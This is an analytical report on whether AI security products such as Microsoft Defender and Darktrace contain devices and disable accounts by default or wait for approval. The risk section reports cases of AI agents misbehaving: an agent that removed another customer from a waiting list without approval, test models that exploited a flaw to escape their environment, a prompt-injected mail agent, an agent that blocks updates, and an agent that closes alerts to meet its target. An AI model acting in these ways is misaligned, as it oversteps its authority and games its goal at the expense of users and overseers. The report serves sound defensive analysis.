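# What AI security products do without approval: default settings, 2024 to 2026

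## How a security product is given authority to act

Products that protect an organization's computers can cut a laptop off from the network, disable an employee's account, delete a message from every mailbox it reached, or close an alert so that no person looks at it. For each action, the vendor chooses a default, which is the setting that applies if the customer changes nothing after the feature becomes available. By default, the product may act without asking, prepare the action and wait for a person to approve it, or do nothing until the customer turns the feature on. Vendors now also sell AI agents that investigate alerts, and some of these agents can take the same actions.

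### From alert to cleanup

These settings affect the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, says the core work of every SOC is to collect data, detect threats in it, sort the alerts, investigate some of them and respond to the real attacks. Much of the data comes from two kinds of software. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers logs from across the organization and searches them for suspicious patterns. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual computers and monitors activity on them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 86% of respondents' teams respond to endpoint alerts, more than respond to any other trigger.

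In a hypothetical case, an employee in the accounts department opens an invoice attached to an email. The invoice starts a script that tries to read the passwords stored in the browser, and the EDR software on the laptop raises an alert.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether an alert shows a real attack or a false alarm, and what to do about it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred, followed by an estimate of its severity and urgency. For the laptop, an analyst would check who sent the invoice, whether colleagues received it too, and whether the IT department itself uses the script. If the department does use it, the analyst closes the alert.

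If it isn't, the analyst moves to containment: limiting the attack by cutting off a device, account or network address. The laptop stays switched on but loses its connection to everything except the security product's own servers. The analyst probably disables the employee's account as well, since the passwords may already be gone. Remediation follows, which is removing or reversing what the attack left behind, here the script and the copies of the email in other mailboxes. (NIST calls this stage eradication and lists disabling breached accounts under it. Vendors usually sell that action as containment, because it shuts the attacker out.)

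An analyst who closes a real alert leaves the attacker inside, and one who isolates a healthy laptop stops somebody's work. NIST notes that teams sometimes delay containment to watch an attacker and gather evidence, and that the attacker may use the delay to reach other systems. It advises organizations to consider letting security software carry out some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, but to make sure people can still choose and perform these actions by hand.

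The usual argument for automation is alert volume. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organizations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many of them leave nearly half uninvestigated. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study that found 4,484 alerts a day, 67% of them ignored. By either count, many alerts are never reviewed by a person, so without automation, often no decision would be made about them.

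### Three kinds of automation

The oldest kind is a detector with a built-in response, such as antivirus software that quarantines a file it recognizes as malicious. The vendor designs both the detection and the response, and the customer can usually adjust or disable them. The detector may well use machine learning, and the vendor may well advertise it as AI, but the response is still fixed in advance.

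A playbook, or stored workflow, is a sequence of automated steps that a trigger starts. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs these playbooks. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, a playbook sets certain actions for specific events, such as isolating the source of the event in the network. The practitioners' volume of the same guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), reserves automated response for SOAR and leaves log collection and analysis to security information and event management (SIEM) software. Products don't always keep these functions separate. Microsoft Sentinel, for instance, has rules that tag, assign or close incidents without a playbook, as well as rules that start one.

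Workflows are rigid, and Mohsin and colleagues argue that predefined rules often fail against new attack patterns. But anyone can read a workflow before it runs and know what it will do to the laptop.

An AI agent built on a large language model has no list of steps for a customer to read in advance. It gets a goal, such as finding out whether a laptop is infected, and chooses which logs to search, what to look up, and whether to stop or go on. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides such a system into triggers that start it, information it takes in, a goal, a model that picks actions, tools to act with, and privileges that determine what the tools may access. The agencies also warn that identical prompts can produce different actions. A customer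 who wants to know the worst an agent could do therefore has to look at its tools and privileges.

Vendors and customers can combine these kinds of authority, and the combination can have more power than its parts. Suppose an agent has permission only to read logs and deliver a verdict, and a workflow isolates any device with the verdict "malicious". The agent can then trigger an isolation that it has no permission to carry out itself.

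### Six questions to ask of a product

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) distinguishes an agent's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (how independently it may do it), and advises security leaders to decide both for each kind of action. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing messages. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. Six questions help determine the authority and autonomy of a finished product.

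1. Is the feature on at the start? It may be on for every customer, off until an administrator enables it, or absent until somebody builds a workflow.
2. What triggers it? An agent that starts on every new alert will act far more often than one that an analyst has to call up. For a detector, the trigger is often a confidence threshold, and the vendor may or may not publish where it lies.
3. What can it do, and to which assets? Isolating one laptop is a nuisance if the verdict is wrong. Isolating the server that checks everybody's logins stops the company.
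4. Who approves? It could be the customer's analyst, the vendor's own staff under a managed service, or nobody. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, and never the agent itself.
5. Under which identity does it act? An agent works under some account, and that account fixes what it is permitted to do. The same guidance asks for a separate identity for each agent, with minimal permissions. It describes a "confused deputy", a highly privileged agent that a user with few privileges talks into doing what the user couldn't do directly. The logs then show a trusted agent going about its work.
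6. How does the customer exclude or undo an action? An exclusion is a user, device or address that the customer has exempted from automatic action. Undoing ranges from easy (reconnecting the laptop) to impossible (recovering a permanently deleted message).

Official advice does not settle when a security product should be allowed to act without approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends human approval for actions that have high impact or change the state of a system. It also recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Isolating a laptop, which may be the most ordinary containment action, changes the laptop's state, so under the first recommendation it needs human approval. But it is also narrow and reversible, and a customer can approve it in advance, so the second recommendation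 appears to allow the product to do it autonomously.

### Four labels

Every action falls under one of four labels, depending on the answers about its starting state and about approval. In the table, the alert about the accountant's laptop arrives at 2 a.m.

| Label | Meaning | What happens to the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by default | The product acts without approval, and the customer never switched the action on | The product isolates it within minutes, under a setting that no administrator ever touched |
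| Runs once set up | The customer must enable or build the feature, after which it acts without approval for each case | The product isolates it within minutes, because an administrator turned the feature on in March |
| Waits for approval | The product prepares the action and a person must confirm it | It stays connected until an analyst confirms the isolation |
| Recommends only | The product gives a verdict or advice and has no action prepared to run | It stays connected until an analyst reads the advice and isolates it with another tool |

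Each action has its own label, so one product can have several. For example, a product might quarantine a script by default but wait for approval before isolating the machine. Approval means that a person approves the particular case. An administrator who agrees once to all future isolations has set up the feature, and those isolations then run without approval.

Researchers have proposed finer scales. Mohsin and colleagues use five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, and Zeltser adapts five from the standard for self-driving cars. Both scales measure how independently the product acts, so both would put "runs by default" and "runs once set up" on the same level. That is reasonable for describing what happens when the product acts, but it leaves out who decided to allow the action. Zeltser's scheme assumes that a security leader grants the authority and records it with an accountable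 person and an expiry date. When an action runs by default, the vendor has granted the authority, and the customer may not know about it.

### Why the default matters

Many customers seem to use AI tools as supplied. In Crowley's survey, which had 444 responses, 38% said they use vendors' existing AI products without customization, while 31% customize them and 20% build their own. A year earlier, the SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) reported a figure of 42% for use "out of the box". This evidence is weaker than it looks because neither figure measures response settings, and a team can leave a vendor's model alone while switching automatic isolation off. Perhaps more tellingly, 79% of Crowley's respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The remaining 43% have probably not gone through the settings one by one.

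The other reason is the permission the setting gives the product. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test by OpenAI in which AI models, trying to complete a benchmark, got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. To get out of their test environment, the models had to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. A response product can do harm without exploiting a flaw, because it already has permission to disable accounts and cut off machines, which is what the customer installed it to do.

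The simplest way for a security product to do harm is by mistake. If a suspicious script turns out to be the IT department's own and runs on 400 laptops, a product that isolates without asking may isolate all 400. Attackers can also deceive products that use language models, which can take instructions from text they were only supposed to read, a weakness known as prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. An attacker could also try to get an administrator's account disabled. An agent may also pursue the wrong aim. The same guidance includes a hypothetical agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and blocks security updates because they force restarts. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a small real case in which an agent fulfilled its user's request partly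 by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved that, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Similarly, an agent told to keep a SOC's alert queue short could close alerts to do so.

None of this shows that actions should always wait for a person. A protective feature that is off by default does nothing for customers who never change their settings, and those customers may have the fewest staff on duty overnight. The agencies class stopping and calling a human when uncertain as a safe default for agents, but an infected laptop stays connected in the meantime. Still, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that research to date does not support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical SOC work. That conclusion applies much less to an antivirus program quarantining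 a known malicious file.

### What counts as evidence of a default

The best public evidence is the vendor's dated product documentation. It is written for the administrators who run the product, it names the actual setting, and a customer can check it against the screen. Vendors' blog posts, press releases and interviews rank below it because they often don't separate finished features from planned ones. The Australian Signals Directorate tells buyers to ask which parts of an AI capability are in production and which are still on the roadmap. Press reports rank third because reporters seldom have the settings page in front of them and mostly repeat what the vendor said, though press reports may be the only public source when a product has cut off the wrong machines.

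Dates matter because vendors can change a cloud product without the customer installing anything, so a description that was correct in spring may be wrong by autumn. Documentation is good evidence only of what a feature is set to do. Claims about how well the feature works are subject to the directorate's warning that vendor claims, demonstrations and limited testing are not enough.

Some vendors publish no manual, or keep it behind a customer login. When no public document states a default, a buyer can't assume it is off.

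## Automatic containment of devices and accounts in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender is a family of products that monitor an organization's computers, accounts, email and cloud applications. In November 2022 Microsoft added automatic attack disruption, which cuts off devices and accounts during an attack without human approval. It could cut off the accountant's laptop at 2 a.m. and disable the account of the person who uses it. The feature runs by default, and Microsoft has expanded what it can do several times since.

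### From signals to containment

According to Microsoft's June 2026 overview of the feature, Defender first correlates signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. For the laptop, these might be an invoice from an unknown sender, a script that reads the browser's stored passwords, and a login from another country a few minutes later. Each could be innocent, but together they probably indicate an attack. Defender then identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker controls and is using to spread, and contains or disables them.

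Microsoft contrasts attack disruption with playbooks, which customers write themselves, and with ordinary blocking, which relies on a single indicator such as a known malicious file. The feature is still a detector with a built-in response, but it looks at a whole incident and can act on many machines at once. To detect attacks, it uses graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models, which Microsoft trains on Defender's own data, threat intelligence and past incidents. The response comes from a list of actions, so a customer can read in advance what the feature may do to a laptop, though not exactly what will trigger it.

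How much the feature can do depends on which Defender products the customer has deployed. According to Microsoft's undated setup guide, it can contain a device only if the customer has deployed Defender for Endpoint, the EDR product. Detections that rely on signals from cloud applications need the product that collects those signals. For email, the mailboxes must be in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, and must log events such as deletions and changes to inbox rules.

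### What each action blocks

*Contain device* blocks communication with a suspicious device. According to a practitioner's blog post, trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), other computers that run Defender do the blocking, not the suspicious device itself. By that account, a contained laptop could still reach the internet or an old server that doesn't run Defender.

*Contain IP* blocks a network address when the attacker is working from a device that Defender doesn't manage or hasn't discovered. Microsoft labels the feature a preview, so customers can use it before its full release, and it may change. If the address belongs to a critical asset, Defender uses more specific blocks, which are meant to stop the attack from spreading without interrupting people's work.

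*Isolate device*, also a preview, takes effect on the compromised machine itself, which keeps little more than its connection to the required security services.

*Contain user* restricts an account on the devices that Defender protects. An attacker who has stolen the accountant's password can no longer use it to log in to those devices, open files on them or communicate with them over certain network paths. Defender doesn't disable the account in the system that manages the organization's logins, so the attacker could presumably still use the password to read the accountant's email from a device that Defender doesn't protect.

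*Disable user* closes that gap by suspending the account itself. How Defender does it depends on where the account lives:

- On-premises accounts are in Active Directory, the login system that an organization runs on its own servers. Defender disables them through a domain controller, the server that checks logins, and that server must be running the sensor of another product, Defender for Identity.
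- Synchronized accounts exist in Active Directory and also in Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud login service. Defender disables both copies.
- Cloud-only accounts exist only in Entra ID. Defender disables them there through an application that Microsoft manages.

Defender can automatically disable a cloud account in Entra ID even if the customer never bought Defender for Identity. Microsoft says that its application first checks the roles of "the signed-in user", but that seems to describe an analyst disabling an account by hand, since nobody has to be signed in when the action is automatic.

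Defender can also act in the login service Okta and in the part of Amazon's cloud that manages accounts and permissions. Both integrations are in preview and work through Microsoft Sentinel, a SIEM product. The actions run only after the customer connects Sentinel to the other service and enables them.

### A default without a switch

The setup guide is mostly a list of prerequisites, such as a qualifying subscription, a recent enough version of the Defender software and the right audit settings on domain controllers. It has no step for an administrator to turn attack disruption on. The June 2026 overview calls the feature "built in". When Microsoft announced user containment in October 2023, it called the action "on-by-default" and told customers they only needed to onboard their devices (connect them to Defender). A November 2026 post on Microsoft's *defender news* page still describes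 attack disruption as on by default.

Defender therefore contains devices, contains users and disables users by default. These actions still count as defaults despite their prerequisites, because customers meet the prerequisites by buying and installing security products, and may never have considered whether those products should disable accounts.

Customers can sort their devices into groups and give each group an automation level, which determines whether Defender cleans up threats automatically or only after approval. The recommended level is "full". According to Microsoft's guide, attack disruption needs no manual approval at that level or at the more cautious "semi" level. To exempt a device group, an administrator has to choose "no automated response".

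That choice would probably also turn off Defender's automated investigations and threat removal for a group of fragile servers, because the same level governs all three features. Microsoft advises against the setting and says to use it only for a limited number of devices.

Attack disruption can also act on devices that run another company's antivirus. Customers often leave Defender's own antivirus in passive mode on these devices, where it doesn't block malware itself, but attack disruption still works in that mode.

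### Exclusions and undoing an action

Customers can also exclude individual accounts, devices and IP addresses. Administrators exclude a single IP address or a range in the "Automated responses" settings of the Defender portal. Microsoft recommends against exclusions because they weaken the protection. Some accounts are still obvious candidates for exclusion, such as the emergency administrator account that a company keeps in case every other login fails.

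Customers can also tailor high-impact actions on a device when they onboard it, using Selective Response Actions, which Microsoft made generally available in June 2026. Microsoft intends the feature for the most sensitive systems, including those that control everyone's logins.

Microsoft Defender marks incidents where it has disrupted an attack with an "Attack Disruption" tag and a yellow banner at the top of the incident page. To reverse an action, an analyst selects the device or account and releases or enables it, according to Microsoft's undated guide to reviewing these incidents. Microsoft warns that releasing something too early may let the attacker continue. Analysts can also query the DisruptionAndResponseEvents table, which lists all disruption actions across the organization.

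Microsoft says that a security team can undo every automatic action, though this does not recover the working time a user loses while locked out. Microsoft describes isolation as time-limited and user containment as temporary. It mentions no such limit for disabled accounts, so a wrongly disabled account presumably stays disabled until somebody notices.

Some organizations run a script that finds current employees' disabled accounts and enables them. Microsoft warns that, during an attack, such a script could reactivate an account that Defender has just disabled.

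### The identity behind the action

To disable an account in Active Directory, the Defender for Identity sensor by default acts as the domain controller's LocalSystem account, which Windows uses for its own core services. On a domain controller, LocalSystem has almost unlimited power over the organization's accounts, far more than the minimal permissions that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want for AI agents. Attack disruption isn't that kind of agent, but the same reasoning applies to it. Customers can choose a different account, and Microsoft tells those who do to check that it has the permissions it needs.

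For cloud-only accounts, the identity is Microsoft's own application, usually named "Microsoft Defender for Identity". Microsoft notes that customers with older installations may see "Radius Aad Syncer" instead, which an administrator could reasonably mistake for an intruder when it appears next to a disabled account.

### What the 99% figure measures

Microsoft acknowledges that security teams may hesitate to let a product act by itself, and its answer is a number. For containment actions, Microsoft says, Defender maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher, based on real production data. This could easily be read as a claim that Defender is 99% sure about each particular laptop. Microsoft defines confidence differently, as the precision of its detectors, which is the share of their positive verdicts that are correct:

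precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

At exactly 99%, one verdict in a hundred is a false alarm. (Microsoft also says that it measures precision by "signal-to-noise ratio". Strictly, that ratio would be 99 to 1, but the meaning is clear enough.)

To keep the figure high, Microsoft first runs each new detector in audit mode to check its verdicts before they have any consequences. It then gradually releases the detectors that meet its requirements to customers. After release, Microsoft continues to classify each detector hit as a true or false positive, using machine-learning outputs, correlation across products and expert judgment. Twenty-four hours a day, its staff also review disruption activity and look for anomalies.

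This is a sensible procedure, and 99% is believable for a feature that is supposed to act only on the clearest cases. But the figure counts detector hits, and one hit may lead Defender to contain several devices and accounts. Defender could be right that an attack is under way and still be wrong about one of the accounts. Microsoft also grades its own detectors, partly with the same kinds of methods that produce the verdicts, so the check might repeat the detectors' mistakes. The overview doesn't break the figure down by customer, and an organization whose administrators use unusual scripts could have a much higher share of false alarms than the average. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses.

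### How the scope grew

In October 2023, Microsoft extended attack disruption to customers who had only the endpoint product, including small businesses. User containment, then in preview, applied even to accounts with the highest permissions. Microsoft reported, from internal data, that the feature had protected 91% of targeted devices from encryption attempts.

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that attack disruption would also work with data from Amazon's cloud, Okta and the email security company Proofpoint. At the same time it introduced predictive shielding, which extends the feature to devices and accounts that the attacker hasn't compromised yet. Microsoft says that as soon as Defender contains a compromised asset, it predicts which paths and tactics the attacker will use next. It bases the prediction on threat intelligence, past incidents and a map of how the organization's devices,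 accounts and permissions connect. It then restricts the likely targets.

Microsoft lists three such restrictions. One prevents a device from starting in Safe Mode, a stripped-down state of Windows that attackers use to get around security software. Another protects Group Policy, which administrators use to send settings to all their Windows computers at once. The third is a milder form of user containment for people whose passwords the attacker may have obtained. It blocks new sessions but leaves existing ones running.

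Microsoft says its principles for establishing confidence also apply to predictive shielding, but precision seems harder to measure here. If Defender restricts an account because an attacker might use it next, and the attacker never does, the prediction may have been wrong or the restriction may have worked.

Microsoft describes one case at an educational institution with a couple of thousand devices. On the second day of the attack, Defender disrupted five compromised accounts, but the attacker had others. On the fifth day, the attacker used Group Policy to send out a setting that disabled Defender's protections. This triggered an alert, Defender paused new policies to the devices within the attacker's reach, and about 85% of devices avoided the harmful setting. About ten minutes later, the attacker tried to distribute ransomware the same way. That attempt encrypted no devices, although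 the attacker did encrypt a limited number over ordinary file sharing. Defender protected about 97% of the devices that the attacker tried to encrypt.

This is the vendor's account of its own success, but it includes some unfavorable facts, such as that the attacker continued using other accounts for three days. It also shows how broad a predictive action can be. Seven hundred devices applied the pause, which presumably also blocked the IT department's legitimate new policies while it lasted.

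The newest addition is vulnerability shielding, which entered preview in November 2026. It protects systems that have a known flaw until the customer installs the fix, for example by restricting which machines can connect to them. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026), the default depends on whether an attack is under way. Before an attack, an AI agent can propose a shield, but the customer must approve it. During an attack, attack disruption applies shields automatically. Customers can exclude devices, roll back a shield or turn shielding off. Also in November 2026, Microsoft announced that Defender can automatically disable compromised accounts on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code.

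| Date | Addition | Status at that date | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Contain user | Preview | Runs by default |
| November 2025 | Restrictions on Safe Mode and Group Policy | Preview | Apparently runs by default |
| March 2026 | User containment based on predictions | Generally available | Apparently runs by default |
| May 2026 | Isolate device | Preview | Probably runs by default |
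| November 2026 | Vulnerability shielding during an attack | Preview | Runs by default |
| November 2026 | Vulnerability shielding before an attack | Preview | Waits for approval |

The dates for predictive shielding come from Microsoft's release notes. Its label is less certain than the one for user containment because Microsoft says that Defender applies the restrictions automatically, which does not necessarily mean that they are on for every customer.

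By November 2026, Microsoft was reporting about 68,000 disrupted attacks a month. Even if that count is generous, Defender is taking these actions routinely.

### Automatic isolation and the QNET case

Microsoft released automatic device isolation in preview in May 2026. It says it added the feature because containing the user is often enough when an attacker is moving through a network with stolen passwords, but not when malicious code is already running on the machine. Previously, an analyst had to step in at that point. The preview covers workstations but not servers. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* adds that it requires Plan 2 of the endpoint product, which is aimed at large organizations.

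In November 2025, half a year before the preview, Microsoft wrote in its marketing that attack disruption could "isolate endpoints". Microsoft may have meant *contain device*, which is a weaker action.

To present the new action, Microsoft published the case of QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. An employee opened a malicious file, which used mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program, to fetch more code from the attacker's server. The rest took about two minutes:

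| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | The fetched code runs, and two detection engines raise alerts within the same second |
| 09:25:02 | Defender has correlated the alerts and selects isolation |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation begins |
| 09:25:28 | The device is cut off from everything except Defender |

The time from first detection to isolation was 128 seconds, including 102 seconds to reach the decision. No analyst acted during that time. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the device and no sign that the attacker had reached another device.

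Microsoft chose this case to advertise the feature and included a quotation from a satisfied customer. The 128 seconds are counted from the first alert, and the attack may have started well before that. In the post's timeline, the employee opened the file at some point between 08:30 and 09:22, but a table further down gives the time as about 09:23:20. How far the attacker got is also unclear, because the post says that isolation came before the second stage of the attack could establish itself on the machine, yet its timeline lists early signs of the second stage doing so at 09:23:20. The case is decent evidence that isolation can run from start to finish without a person, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if Defender had waited for one.

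### Whether customers chose isolation

Isolation still appears to be in preview. The June 2026 overview labels it as a preview, and Microsoft announced no full release in its monthly news for July and August or in its main Defender announcement in November. In May, CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reported that there was no date for a full release. It also mentioned a SANS Institute paper warning that, in certain conditions, an attacker could use the automatic response against a company's own accounts.

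Existing customers probably received isolation without making a new decision, though this is harder to establish. Microsoft's release note describes isolation as something attack disruption "can now" do, and the overview lists it beside the actions that already run by default. The setup guide lists no separate setting for it. Microsoft describes QNET as simply having attack disruption enabled.

Still, none of these documents states that every eligible customer has it. The trackr.live post discusses what defenders should understand "before turning this on", which implies that customers have to turn it on, although the wording may just be loose. Some customers may also avoid preview features altogether. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a post about endpoint security, says that security teams need to adopt new capabilities quickly while protecting critical systems from avoidable disruption.

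If isolation was added automatically, a customer who accepted attack disruption in 2023, when it could contain a user, had a product that could also take that user's laptop off the network by the summer of 2026. Administrators can prevent this by excluding particular devices or setting the devices' group to "no automated response", but they first need to know that the new action exists.

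## Autonomous response on the network

Microsoft Defender works mostly through software on each computer. Network detection and response products instead monitor the traffic between computers, so they also cover printers, cameras and old servers that can't run security software. Darktrace, a British company, sells one of the best known. Its response feature can cut off a device, as Defender's device containment does, but Darktrace's customers can choose whether it needs approval first. Darktrace first called the feature Antigena, then RESPOND, and now calls it Autonomous Response.

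### From unusual traffic to a block

Darktrace's product starts by learning what is normal on the customer's own network, whereas antivirus software looks for known malicious files. According to a 2018 Darktrace white paper, the product analyzes traffic to build a "pattern of life" for every user and device, and for the relationships between them. For an accountant's laptop, the pattern might include connections to the payroll server, two banks' websites and a printer, mostly on weekdays. The product updates the pattern as the traffic changes.

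Suppose the script from the invoice connects at 2 a.m. to a server that no computer in the company has contacted before. The time and the destination are both unusual, but neither proves an attack, since a new supplier's website is also unusual on the first visit. The product therefore combines such signs into a threat score and responds once the score passes a threshold. Darktrace calls its detection rules models, and some of them include a response. Judging by its name, one of these, "File then New Outbound Block", responds when a device downloads a suspicious file and then opens new outgoing connections.

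Like Defender's attack disruption, this detector has a built-in response, but the trigger depends on what is normal at each company, so two customers with identical settings may see different responses to the same traffic.

A product that learns from existing traffic can learn to treat risky activity as normal. *Hola VPN Abuse* (Kim, 2026), a Darktrace incident report, describes customers whose devices ran Hola, a program that can route strangers' internet traffic through its users' computers. Some of these devices had used Hola before the suspected attack began, and Kim suggests that the older traffic may have made the malicious traffic harder to notice.

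### How responses escalate

Darktrace's main argument for its approach is that other products respond too crudely. Heinemeyer (2022), in *What is Autonomous Response and how does it work across the enterprise?*, writing as the company's director of threat hunting, says that a product that can only allow or block will either interrupt legitimate work or let attacks continue. Darktrace therefore grades its responses:

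| Response | What the laptop can still do |
|---|---|
| Block connections to one address and port | Connect to everything else |
| Enforce the group's pattern of life | Make connections that it or similar devices usually make |
| Enforce the device's own pattern of life | Make only its own usual connections |
| Block all outgoing connections | Receive connections, but start none |
| Quarantine the device | Nothing on the network |

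The product can end a single connection by sending a TCP reset, a message that tells a computer to close it. The white paper also lists changing network settings, changing permissions and freezing accounts. Darktrace's *AI neutralizes IoT attack that threatened to disrupt the Tokyo Olympics* calls quarantine the most severe action.

The product doesn't have to go through every step. Darktrace's *Stopped in its tracks* describes a ransomware case in which the product began blocking unusual connections one second after detecting the ransomware and kept the block in place for five minutes. The attacker had encrypted only four files when the block began. The product then quarantined the device for 24 hours. In another case, from 2019, it proposed at 08:03 that a device be restricted to its normal behavior, and at 08:43 it proposed a harsher action because the attack was still spreading.

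These durations come from individual cases and may differ for other customers. The time limit reduces the harm from a wrong block, because the block ends even if nobody notices it. However, an attacker may only need to wait for a block to expire.

### Three modes

*Darktrace Active AI Security Platform*, reseller Integrity360's listing in the British government's catalog of cloud services, gives three settings for Autonomous Response: passive, human confirmation and fully autonomous.

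In passive mode, the product only reports. Darktrace's *The age of algorithms* calls this "a trust-building setting" in a case about a city's email. In human confirmation mode, the product prepares a response, but a member of the security team must approve it, either in the product's main interface or with one click in a mobile app. The app sends a notification when an attack is in progress. In autonomous mode (called active mode in Darktrace's older documents), the product acts at once, within any limits the customer has set. For the accountant's laptop, passive mode corresponds to "recommends only", human confirmation mode to "waits for approval", and autonomous mode, if the customer chose it, to "runs once set up".

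Customers can combine the modes. According to the white paper, a mode can apply to the whole organization or to a particular device, system or group of users. An undated Darktrace product page from the RESPOND period says customers can also limit the feature to certain times, devices or events. The mode can also depend on the threat. Darktrace's *BlackMatter's smash and grab tactics and the need for RESPOND* reports that, after one ransomware attack, the company offered the customer active mode for signs of ransomware on all the customer's computers and servers.

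A company could therefore let the product quarantine laptops by itself at night, require it to ask an analyst during office hours, and never let it touch the payroll server without approval. This flexibility probably still exists, though most of the documents describing it are several years old. *Under Medusa's Gaze* (Zaharka, 2026) describes a customer that had required manual confirmation "for all actions" in late 2025, which suggests that the product also offered other settings.

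Under Darktrace's managed service, Darktrace's own analysts review the product's actions and may extend or escalate them on the customer's behalf, according to Security Buyer's *Darktrace Launches Managed Detection & Response Service*.

Since November 2026, AI assistants have also had access to part of the approval process. That month, Darktrace's *Introducing Darktrace MCP* announced the general release of a server that connects assistants to the company's products. For the network product, an assistant can retrieve a summary of active and pending responses. For Secure AI, a separate product that monitors the use of AI, it can confirm, extend or clear a response. Darktrace advises customers to keep human oversight of disruptive actions and offers a read-only connection. But if a customer let an assistant confirm responses on its own, those responses would no longer wait for a person's approval,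 even in the mode called human confirmation.

### Which mode a new deployment starts in

Darktrace's public product pages and incident reports describe these modes but do not specify which one is the default. The company keeps more detailed guidance in a customer portal. Darktrace's *CVE-2026-1731*, a 2026 post about attacks on a remote-access product, tells customers to make sure they have configured Autonomous Response correctly and refers them to the portal for suggested actions.

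Older public material points to confirmation mode as the initial setting. *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) calls it "a starter mode". In 2022, Heinemeyer wrote that many organizations initially chose it and often switched to autonomous mode within a few weeks. In Darktrace's *Keep the car running*, the motoring organization AAA Washington says it began with confirmation mode because it was risk-averse. Darktrace's *Autonomous Response stops a runaway Trickbot intrusion* reports the same setting at another customer, which already had an intruder when it installed the product.

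None of this establishes a default. AAA Washington describes a choice it made, and a customer can choose confirmation mode whatever the product's initial setting is. The articles are also old. In an undated interview with Investment Reports, Darktrace says it deploys the system as a "dial", starting at level one and turning it up as customers come to trust it. Level one could be either confirmation mode or passive mode.

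More recent incident reports suggest that someone has to enable Autonomous Response and decide which devices it covers. Zaharka writes that it stopped attacks early "when enabled". *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Evzona, 2026) describes a customer that had enabled it but hadn't fully configured it on the devices the attacker reached. In a January 2025 post about a former employee who stole files, Darktrace reports that the feature wasn't active. A 2026 Darktrace press release advertises responses "without waiting on a human when immediate action is required", but this describes what the product can do, not its default settings.

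Autonomous blocking most likely runs once set up, but this is an inference from the evidence here. A buyer should ask Darktrace to confirm the starting mode in writing, and could also ask who does the setup. According to Integrity360's listing, new customers get a dedicated account team and on-site training, so a Darktrace employee may well recommend or select the mode during the first week.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell which account the product acts under. Darktrace can close a connection with a TCP reset without an account on the laptop, but it needs permissions in the system that manages logins to freeze the accountant's login. A customer would want to know how broad those permissions are.

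A buyer can't infer from Darktrace's modes how the network products of Vectra AI, Cisco or Fortinet behave, and so has to ask the same six questions about each. Vectra AI publishes much of the relevant documentation on the web, including its deployment guides, one of which covers the settings that administrators should configure after the initial deployment.

### An infection before office hours

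Darktrace regularly publishes accounts of attacks on customers who used confirmation mode, and usually says what autonomous mode would have done. The case in Darktrace (2022) predates 2024, but it gives times to the minute, so readers can check the company's conclusion.

On August 10, 2022, a customer in the Asia-Pacific region connected a new device that was reachable from the internet. Over the next five days, the device received thousands of failed connections over SSH, a protocol for controlling computers remotely, before one succeeded.

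| Local time, August 15 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | An outsider logs in, stays for around an hour and a half, and uploads about 3.3 MB |
| 06:07 | The device downloads a ZIP file from an Iraqi site that is almost unknown on this network |
| 06:36 | Darktrace proposes to block all outgoing connections for an hour |
| 06:59 | The device downloads two programs disguised as text files |
| 07:04 | The device repeatedly tries to reach the attacker's control servers |
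| 08:54 | The customer quarantines the device by hand |

The two programs were probably XorDDoS, malware that takes over Linux machines and uses them to flood other systems with traffic. Nobody approved the block at 06:36. Darktrace supposes the customer's staff hadn't started work yet, which seems likely. Darktrace's analysts later alerted the customer to the attempts to reach the control servers.

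The malware's attempts continued after the quarantine. Darktrace counted hundreds of thousands of attempts before the customer removed the device from the network on September 7. The customer's firewall seems to have stopped them, so the damage appears to have been limited.

A block at 06:36 would very probably have stopped the download at 06:59, because the device itself requested those files. That benefit would have required blocking one device's outgoing traffic for at most an hour. The times don't support Darktrace's stronger conclusion that autonomous mode would have "entirely prevented" the attack.

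But the intruder had already been on the device at midnight, more than six hours before Darktrace proposed anything, and had uploaded data to it. Blocking outgoing connections doesn't remove an intruder and may not stop the same person from logging in again. The block would also have expired at 07:36, which was 78 minutes before the customer acted at 08:54.

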